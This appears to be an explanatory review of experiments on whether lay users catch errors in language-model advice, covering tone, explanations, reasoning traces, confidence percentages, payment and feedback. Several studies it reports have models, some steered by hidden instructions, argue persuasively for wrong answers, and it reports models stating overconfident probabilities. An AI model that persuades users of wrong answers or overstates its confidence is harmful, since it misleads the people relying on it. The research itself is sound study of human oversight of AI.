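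Readers who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations, while those who flagged one rated it at 1.99. A coffee seller who hoped to be told to cut her price would have little reason to check whether the argument accounted for a rival. If it left the rival out and she didn't notice, she would probably trust the advice about as much as a sound argument.

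### What a confident tone does

The researchers also varied how confident each explanation sounded, again at random. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used "definitely" or "without doubt".

| Tone | Flagged as containing an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error, but they didn't say they trusted the model more, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect.

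Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording reduces scrutiny. But their averages seem to include the sound explanations, since the three rates average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of explanation and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to flag any explanation, without making them worse at telling good arguments from bad. However, the paper reports that the effect was largest for missing steps, which would be hard to explain by a general drop in suspicion alone.

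### Questioning a model that is wrong

Readers in the moral study could only judge a finished text. In the two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, people could also question the model or search the web, and the model's wrong answers were its own mistakes.

In the chat experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer with a probability, talked to the model and then revised. The model was an old OpenAI model (the paper names GPT-3.5 in some places and GPT-4 in others). When the researchers asked it the questions directly beforehand, it got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew that it was usually but not always correct.

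People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift would take someone who began undecided to 82% confidence in a right answer and 69% confidence in a wrong one.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (about 38%) where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 12, the person made a slip, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. By this count, questioning the model exposed about one in five of its wrong answers. Overall, participants were right 71% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the model's original answers.

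Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards its preferred answer than the other half did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned the comparison of accuracy on wrong answers, so it needs repeating. Reading both arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy, and it left people's final probabilities slightly further from the truth, partly because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right.

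### When research makes people surer of a mistake

The web-search experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's written answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Afterwards, they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

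The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what people already believe. Someone who finds support for any claim in the model's argument may take it as support for the conclusion. But the questions were hard, and some participants may simply have found misleading material.

If the researchers are right, checking an argument claim by claim would be a poor way to find a missing step. The coffee seller could confirm the cost of a cup, the rival's current price and the number of customers in the street. She would find every figure correct and feel surer about cutting her price.

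Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which the same model had written to help people check its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as those who had seen them, but their scores varied much more. Nearly everyone who saw the answers scored close to the model's own 75%. Among the ten who didn't, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people with advice, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but advice may have held back the people who were best at the research and helped those who were worst.

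### Do more able people catch more errors?

Most findings about who notices errors are correlational, because researchers can randomly assign errors, verdicts and tones, but not ability.

An early experiment on mathematics is often read as evidence that weaker users miss more errors. For *From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block*, Kim and Moon (2024) recruited 349 students at two Korean universities in autumn 2023. About half had to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and the rest could search the web but not use a chatbot. Everyone did a reading and writing task, plus either a mathematics task or an algorithm-design task. The errors were ones ChatGPT made on its own, rather than ones the researchers planted.

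Average mathematics scores were clearly lower with ChatGPT, while scores on the other two tasks did not differ significantly. Because the researchers assigned ChatGPT at random, the drop in mathematics is a causal result. Kim and Moon interpret this as weaker students being unable to tell ChatGPT's wrong answers from its right ones, but they compared final scores and did not show which students accepted which wrong answers. The students with ChatGPT had also lost access to a search engine, which could also have lowered their scores.

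In the printed example, ChatGPT set out the correct steps in order but gave a wrong result. A student who followed the method without redoing the sum would have found it convincing. Only 6.8% of the ChatGPT group said they had reworded a question, checked that the answer was correct and then submitted it. Current models make far fewer mistakes on problems at this level, so the drop in scores is out of date even if the explanation for it is right.

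The chat experiment in *Confirmation bias* measured ability separately. People who were better with numbers gave more accurate final answers (a correlation of 0.25), and so did those who were better at formal logic (0.15). Scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly related to accuracy. These correlations cover all the questions, including those where the model was right, so they are weak evidence about who catches its errors. They also lost statistical significance when the researchers analysed several influences together.

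Training in the subject should help more than general ability, because users who can solve the problem themselves can compare their answer with the model's. But limited training may not be enough. In the experiment on economic policy, students who had taken university economics courses were not measurably better at picking the accurate adviser.

### Does knowing about AI help?

A user who can't judge an answer might still know when models tend to fail. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, looked for this advantage among 246 American adults who answered 20 logic questions from the law-school entrance test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per question. The researchers did not plant any errors in its answers.

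On average, participants thought they had answered 16.5 of the 20 questions correctly, but they had answered only 13.0 correctly, so they made about twice as many mistakes as they believed. They also overestimated ChatGPT's score, putting it at nearly 18 on average, when ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.7. Some participants must have entered numbers above the maximum of 20, which would inflate the average estimate.

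Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative. People were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For 36 of the 246, confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These figures measure error detection only indirectly, because someone who catches and corrects ChatGPT's mistake should feel confident in the final answer.

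People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was small (0.21). Two other parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant link with overestimation. Higher ratings on all three parts correlated with higher confidence but not with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated themselves, so those who overrate their scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI, and the result doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges.

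In a follow-up with 452 people, those with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points and those without it by 3.9, so the study also doesn't show that ChatGPT made people overconfident. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, a news report by Dolan (2025), nevertheless says that AI use may distort self-assessment.

AI may change who overestimates their performance. Without AI, people who do badly on such tests usually overrate themselves most (the Dunning–Kruger effect). Dolan reports that low and high scorers who used ChatGPT overrated themselves by similar amounts. The raw averages in the preprint differ, at 4.5 points for the lowest-scoring group and 1.7 for the highest, but sorting people by score exaggerates such gaps because the lowest group includes people who were merely unlucky. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to account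 for this and found no sign that weaker ChatGPT users were worse at judging themselves. The Dunning–Kruger effect did appear in an earlier sample of people without AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, suggests that this is because a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the work reveals less about how much she understands.

People who used ChatGPT to check their own answers didn't clearly score higher than people who relied on it heavily. By their own descriptions, 59% relied on it heavily, often pasting in the question and taking the answer, while 22% worked out an answer first and then checked it with ChatGPT. The paper reports an average score of 10.5 for the checkers and 13.3 for a small leftover group, but the group scores combine to roughly the overall average only if those two figures are swapped. Even then, the checkers would have scored only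 0.3 points higher than the people who relied on ChatGPT heavily. People also chose their own approach, so a difference in scores could reflect ability instead of method.

People's attitudes to AI may predict whether they notice its errors better than their knowledge of it does. Park and colleagues cite work by Beck and others in which attitudes predicted error detection better than demographics did, and people who viewed AI favourably relied on it too much. This is a correlation too, and sceptics who flag more errors may also reject more good advice.

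## Do explanations and answer format help users find errors?

A company that runs a chatbot can decide what its users see, though not how much they know. It can show an answer alone, or add an explanation, links to sources, the model's confidence as a percentage, or the reasoning trace, which is the text a reasoning model produces before its answer. An explanation gives lay users something to check, but it also makes the answer more convincing. If it makes right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount, it won't help users tell them apart.

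Three experiments with language models seem to disagree about whether explanations help users find errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers to trivia questions. Palod and colleagues used science and mathematics exam problems, and concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But Cohen and colleagues found that, on logic questions from the law-school entrance test, people corrected 47.5% of a model's wrong answers when they saw its explanations and 27.5% when they saw only its answers. None of the three experiments used games or economic questions.

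### Explanations and sources on trivia questions

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. Half of its answers were wrong. Participants saw both right and wrong answers in each of four formats: alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, and with both an explanation and links.

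The researchers produced the explanations by asking GPT-4o to justify the right answer and, separately, the wrong one. The errors were therefore deliberate, although the researchers say the text resembled what GPT-4o wrote when asked only the question. The links led to real pages with mostly accurate information.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) |
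|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, are negative for the first two formats because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Many participants probably found Theta's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones before they read any argument.

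Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues conclude. But acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and by less than 5 for wrong ones, so there is no sign that explanations made people worse at telling them apart. They didn't make people good at it either. When participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer, explanations of right and wrong answers scored almost the same (5.52 and 5.51).

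Explanations also discouraged questions. After seeing a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the answer included an explanation. An explanation could therefore hide an error by satisfying a user who would otherwise have asked a follow-up question.

Asking the model follow-up questions may not help much, though. In a preliminary study by the same team, 16 people answered questions by chatting with ChatGPT and then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. All three changes were from wrong to right, but in two of them ChatGPT itself had switched to the right answer. People's confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

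### What links can and can't expose

In the main experiment, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance back up by almost 9 points.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be because those who clicked were more careful or already had doubts.

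Links work best when the error is a false fact. One question in the preliminary study was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake by checking a source. Many errors in strategic advice aren't false facts. A user can read the rules of a second-price auction and may still not see why it is a mistake to bid below one's value, and advice that leaves out a rival's response may contain no false claim to look up.

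### Numbers that contradict the answer

Three of the twelve explanations that GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

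The researchers did not plant these contradictions or assign them at random, and the three questions where they occurred may have been easier for other reasons. If the contradictions caused the difference, they helped some readers, but most still accepted an answer that the explanation disproved.

Park and colleagues' readers did much better, flagging 69% of contradictions in moral arguments. Those readers had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, while Kim and colleagues asked people only for the right answer. The tasks also differ in other ways, but readers who aren't looking for errors may not check a calculation such as 213 divided by 430.

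Figures in pricing advice also let users check it, but users may not do the calculation that would reveal a mistake. If the owner of the coffee stand gets advice from a model to charge $4.50, with a forecast that she will sell 30 cups, she can calculate that she will earn $105 before rent. To find the mistake, she would also have to calculate her earnings at $3.50, which the advice gives her no reason to do.

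### Do reasoning traces hide errors?

Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to eight hard exam problems. Four of the answers were wrong. About 25 people saw each of five formats, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw GPT-4o mini's summaries of those traces. For the other two groups, DeepSeek V3 wrote new explanations after R1 had answered. One of these groups read arguments that the answer was right, even when it wasn't, and the other read reasons for and against it.

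| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often. By d′ (again calculated from the published rates), they distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. These figures don't support the paper's claims that traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness and that only arguments for and against improve people's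 ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper also reports that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but this conflicts with the result that false trust was highest with the answer alone. The researchers suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. That may well be true, but it would mean that the explanations gave users useful information.

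One-sided explanations come closest to fitting the paper's account, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But acceptance rose more for right answers (about 14 points) than for wrong ones (about 4).

### What the statistical tests can settle

The researchers compared each format only with the arguments for and against, so they didn't test whether a trace is better or worse than no explanation. People accepted significantly more wrong answers with a one-sided explanation than with the arguments for and against (p = 0.017). The corresponding differences for traces (p = 0.14), summaries (p = 0.47) and the answer alone (p = 0.16) could be due to chance. Across all answers, right and wrong, people judged more accurately with the arguments for and against than with the answer alone (p = 0.032).

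Both significant results come from a model that adjusts for differences between people and between problems. Simpler comparisons in the same appendix give ranges that include zero difference. Each d′ in the table has an uncertainty of about ±0.35, because it is based on only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The experiment is too small to rank the formats, but it provides no evidence that traces make errors harder to find.

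The same is true of the participants most like lay users, who said before seeing R1's answer that they could not solve the problem. In these even smaller groups, participants judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace, 57.0% with a summary, 56.7% with arguments on both sides, 51.2% with a one-sided argument and 46.7% with the answer alone.

### How a confusing trace might help

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The share of favourable responses was highest for one-sided explanations (83.0%) and lowest for traces (56.5%). However, a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not show how R1 reached its answer.

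People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found its trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. The published figures imply that 56% of the answers behind unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% behind helpful ones. An unhelpful trace was thus a weak sign of error, but people reacted to it strongly. However, they rated the traces after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

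A trace can show a model going back over a step or considering another method, which a polished explanation would leave out. In the trace that Palod and colleagues print, which runs to several hundred words, the model repeatedly stops to check its work, although its answer is right. A lay user can notice hesitation without understanding the mathematics, but she can't assume that a smooth trace means a right answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether its answer is correct.

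Most users of the best-known chatbots don't have this option. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them something closer to a summary. In the experiment, summaries increased acceptance of correct answers by less than 6 points.

### The case against the answer

Users accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer. In the paper's printed example, however, the argument against is weak. The answer is right, and the model lists mistakes someone might have made in reaching it, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve a result, without identifying a fault in the solution. A list like that could be written for almost any calculation, so it may simply remind readers that the answer could be wrong.

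Strategic advice might benefit more, because its errors are often omissions. A model that recommends a price cut and must also argue against it might point out that the rival could match the new price. The owner would then see the step that the first argument omitted. This works only if the model produces the relevant objection. If it wrongly includes rent when pricing a cup, its case against $4.50 might cover the weather and the competition but not whether rent should be included.

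Two-sided arguments also have a drawback when the model is usually right. In the chat experiment described earlier (*Confirmation bias*), where the model was right three times in four, two-sided arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy. R1 was right on only half of the problems that Palod and colleagues selected. If it had been right on three-quarters of them and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, people would have judged about 68% of answers correctly with traces and 64% with two-sided arguments.

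### Why explanations worked better on logic than on puzzles

Cohen and colleagues found opposite patterns in two tasks. In one, 100 science and engineering students worked on visual puzzles that required finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes and picking the missing piece from eight options. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other groups saw answers that were right 60% of the time, and each group scored between 53.5% and 60.5%.

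On these puzzles, the group that saw a language model's explanations adopted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest correction rate of any group. Someone who rejected every wrong answer and guessed among the other seven options would have corrected about 14%. The group that saw probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. With 20 people per group, the differences in correction rates were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

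The groups also received advice from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with explanations, and an image-analysis network produced the answers with probabilities. The researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each group to keep the share of wrong answers the same, so some groups may have seen errors that were harder to correct.

The logic experiment is easier to interpret, because ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers for all 80 students.

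| Shown with the answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were more accurate than every other group (p < 0.001), and only they outperformed the model, which was 60% accurate. They adopted more of the model's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make them follow the model.

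The evidence on recovery is weaker because it comes from only the four questions, out of ten, that the model got wrong. The paper also gives the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which may be a copying error, and reports no direct test of the difference between 47.5% and 27.5%.

### Commenting on every option

The instructions to ChatGPT-5 may explain much of this result. The researchers asked it to write a sentence or two on each of the four options, describing what the option meant and how it related to the question. Readers therefore saw a comment on the right option even when the model had chosen a wrong one. If that comment gave a poor reason for rejecting the right option, or described it in a way that obviously fitted the question, readers could notice.

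This makes the format more like the arguments for and against than a one-sided defence. In both experiments, people caught more errors when the explanation also gave reasons to choose something else than when they saw only the answer. For the coffee stand, an equivalent explanation would comment on each of several prices.

| Price | Cups sold per day | Earnings before rent |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 70 | $105 |
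| $3.50 | 50 | $125 |
| $4.50 | 30 | $105 |

An owner who saw this table could question the advice to charge $4.50 without knowing any economics, but only if the model had included $3.50 and filled in the figures correctly.

Cohen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference between the tasks. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare each claim with the sentence it refers to. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes, and the reader has to turn the description back into a picture before checking it. For some puzzles the model couldn't count the shapes reliably, so the researchers supplied the numbers. But the two experiments also used different models and different kinds of explanation, and the researchers acknowledge they can't say which difference mattered.

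### Written problems and payoff tables

A written business problem resembles the logic questions more than the puzzles because the user's own message contains the facts, and she can compare the advice with them. If the advice lists a cost of $3 per cup when she wrote $1, she can see the discrepancy. The resemblance ends when the important fact is missing from both the question and the answer, for example when neither mentions the rival.

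A payoff table falls in between. Like a puzzle, it has a layout the user must learn to read, but words can identify its cells exactly, which is hard to do with shapes. Suppose the coffee seller with a competitor across the street asks for a table of her daily earnings instead of a paragraph, and that a price cut by either stand would take 20 customers from the other.

| | Rival charges $3 | Rival charges $2.50 |
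|---|---|---|
| She charges $3 | $60 | $20 |
| She charges $2.50 | $75 | $45 |

The paragraph compared only $60 with $75. The table also shows what happens if the rival charges $2.50, so she is more likely to notice that a matched cut would leave her with $45. But she can't decide what to do from the table alone. Cutting the price earns more in either column, so it is a dominant strategy if both stands set their prices once and keep them. If the rival can respond the next morning, she should compare $60 with $45 instead. She could misread the table by treating the rival's price as fixed, and a model could make the same mistake when explaining it.

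None of the experiments described in this section used a payoff table, so how much one would help a lay reader is a guess.

### How sure the model says it is

A confidence percentage is easier to read than an argument, but users need to know how closely it matches the model's accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five older models yes-or-no reasoning questions and had them estimate the chance that each answer was right. All five overestimated it, by 20 to 60 percentage points on average. People who answered a sample of the questions were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

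The researchers then let people revise their answers and confidence after seeing an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Some also saw the model's stated confidence as a percentage. The models made the errors themselves. Both groups became more accurate, by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose even more, so overconfidence increased by 4.2 points among people who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the percentage. Seeing the percentage did not significantly improve accuracy.

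The effect was largest on questions where people were unsure at first, as lay users usually are. With the percentage, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. People who were surer of their first answers hardly changed.

For GPT-4o and o1, lower stated confidence did predict lower accuracy, which fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. The three best models were 14 to 20 points too confident even when they stated 100% confidence, so an answer that GPT-4o or o1 gave with 90% confidence was probably right only about 55% to 60% of the time. A user who knew this would treat "90% sure" as a warning. But people who saw an answer with 80% to 90% confidence became more overconfident without becoming more accurate.

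Cohen and colleagues found a similar problem with ChatGPT-5. When asked how sure it was, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities came from the image network's internal scores and were more spread out. The researchers tested a simple rule on the puzzle results that accepts the network's answer if it leads the next option by more than 10 percentage points and otherwise keeps the student's own answer. This rule would have scored 69.5%, while the students who saw the same probabilities scored 60.5%. Most of the difference came from the network's right answers that students had rejected.

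Comparing the confidence percentages of two different models is even less reliable. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded a tournament in which 23 experienced quiz players worked in teams with AI systems. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen (element 7, midway between 5 and 9), with 87% confidence. The team had already thought of nitrogen and kept it. Across the tournament, when the players and the systems disagreed, choosing by stated confidence did little better than chance.

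### Wording, length and polish

Wording can also change how people use correct information. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people with medical training answered questions from the American medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis, and then revised their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but they changed a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.8% of cases.

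In one of these cases, a patient had earwax but could hear well. The model's analysis suggested that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, and a participant abandoned the right answer for that reason. Among people who began with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model's answer was wrong, and 5.6% did when it was right. The second group can't have been copying the model's answer.

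The analyses differed in content as well as wording, so these cases don't show the effect of wording alone. Cheng and colleagues separated the two only in a test where other language models played the decision-makers. The most common reason participants gave for changing their answers was that they regarded the model as an expert, which has more to do with its reputation than its phrasing. Park and colleagues provide better evidence because they assigned tone at random. They found that confident wording made readers less likely to report an error.

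The effect of length is harder to judge because none of these experiments varied length alone. One participant in the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues said they would rely on ChatGPT more if it explained more. Palod and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and others in which people who saw models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. But in Palod and colleagues' own experiment, the raw traces could be much longer than the one-sided explanations, and people found the traces less helpful and accepted slightly fewer wrong answers when they saw them. This may be because a short, tidy argument is more persuasive than a long, untidy one.

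### The signs people use, and the signs that work

Gor and colleagues also studied how the quiz players chose between explanations. They measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether the players would choose it.

| Feature of the explanation | What it predicted | How often the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|
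| Understanding of the question | Whether the answer was right | 76% |
| Coherent reasoning | Whether the answer was right | 72% |
| Use of quotations | Whether players chose it | 70% |
| Similarity in meaning to the question | Whether players chose it | 66% |
| Words shared with the question | Whether players chose it | 63% |

Only one feature, whether the explanation tied its claims to specific evidence such as a clue in the question, was among the six best predictors of both. Players were also more likely to give up a wrong answer when an explanation cited such clues. These are correlations, and the players were experts at this kind of question. A language model rated understanding and coherence, and it may have given higher ratings when it recognised the right answer, which a lay reader couldn't do.

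The signs that help users find errors may also differ between subjects. In the economics problems described earlier, an irrelevant passage sharply reduced the number of right answers but barely affected how coherent the answers were. Evidence from the question could also mislead users in these problems. An argument for charging $4.50 would include the coffee seller's rent and sales, so it would look better grounded than an argument for $3.50 that left out the rent.

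## Do people catch more errors when they are paid, warned or told the right answers?

Without changing what its chatbot shows, a company could try to help users catch errors by giving them a reason to check, telling them how often the model is wrong, or showing them the right answers afterwards. Researchers have tried all three, but not with auctions, prices or investments. Their participants solved short puzzles, recalled details from films, answered science questions, worked out who was lying and, in one case, commanded aircraft in a video game.

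### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

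In the first experiment, 359 people did the puzzles in a university laboratory, and 238 of them could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification either way.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If each rejection counts as a flag, the hit rate was 20.2%, the false alarm rate was 7.3% and d′ was about 0.6. People may have consulted the chatbot mainly when they were unsure, so these figures probably overstate how readily they would follow its advice if they saw it on every puzzle.

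The effect on accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it is measured across all the puzzles. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of them. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who said they trusted AI more followed more of the wrong advice, and people who did better on a short intelligence test followed less of it.

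### Payment and feedback together

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid 238 of 450 online participants 20 cents for each right answer and entered them in a $20 lottery. These participants also learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
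|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first three rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and the d′ values come from the published rates.

Participants who received the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often and correct advice slightly less often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all advice. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

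The feedback could have taught participants that the chatbot was unreliable, but not which answers to reject, because its errors came at random. They probably told right answers from wrong ones by working on the puzzles themselves. They also did much better on the puzzle without the chatbot, which suggests the same thing. Most people can check the price of a ball by adding two numbers. Trying harder may help much less on a question the user can't readily solve, such as what to bid in an unfamiliar auction.

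The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

### Paying people who can say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment without telling people whether they were right. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer by leaving a blank or writing "I don't know". The adviser, the language model Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly. The model produced these errors itself, but the researchers chose the questions to provoke them.

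Without payment, people who had no access to the model gave the right answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for those who had it. The researchers assigned access at random, so the model's advice must have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right.

In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With the model available, these payments raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. The table shows the middle experiment, with 843 people, in which the researchers reminded paid participants of the payment rule before every question.

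| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No model, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Model available, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| Model available, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the participant has a better than even chance of being right. Based on these averages, paid participants would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the model and about 36 cents with it. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

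The payment gave participants a good reason to decline when unsure, but the model made them feel sure, so they probably saw little reason to decline. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, paid participants rated theirs at 74 out of 100 with the model and 38 without it. Answering is the right choice for someone who really has a 74% chance of being right.

Payment seems to have worked partly by making people ask for advice less often. In the experiment above, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions when paid, down from 5.3. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically and payment still raised accuracy, so people must also have rejected more of the advice they saw. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere.

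Because the model was almost never right, the experiments can't show whether payment improved people's judgment or just made them warier. A participant who became suspicious of everything the model wrote would have scored better in these experiments but worse with a reliable adviser. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest of the six questions right.

### Four right answers, then a wrong one

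In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback without paying participants for accuracy. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball would be smoother than the Earth scaled down to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

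The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers chose which answer it argued for, so they controlled when it was wrong. It was right on all of the first four questions, half of them (in two of the experiments) or none. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the adviser persuaded 95% of the students for whom its first four answers had all been right, 80% of those for whom half had been right and 61% of those for whom all had been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the corresponding groups, so its earlier errors had no measurable effect.

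The third experiment assigned feedback at random among 420 students. It also made the fifth question a harder test of the adviser by using the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, some students saw only a one-line hint that named an answer.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Feedback | Accepted the wrong answer after a conversation | Accepted the wrong answer after a hint |
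|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

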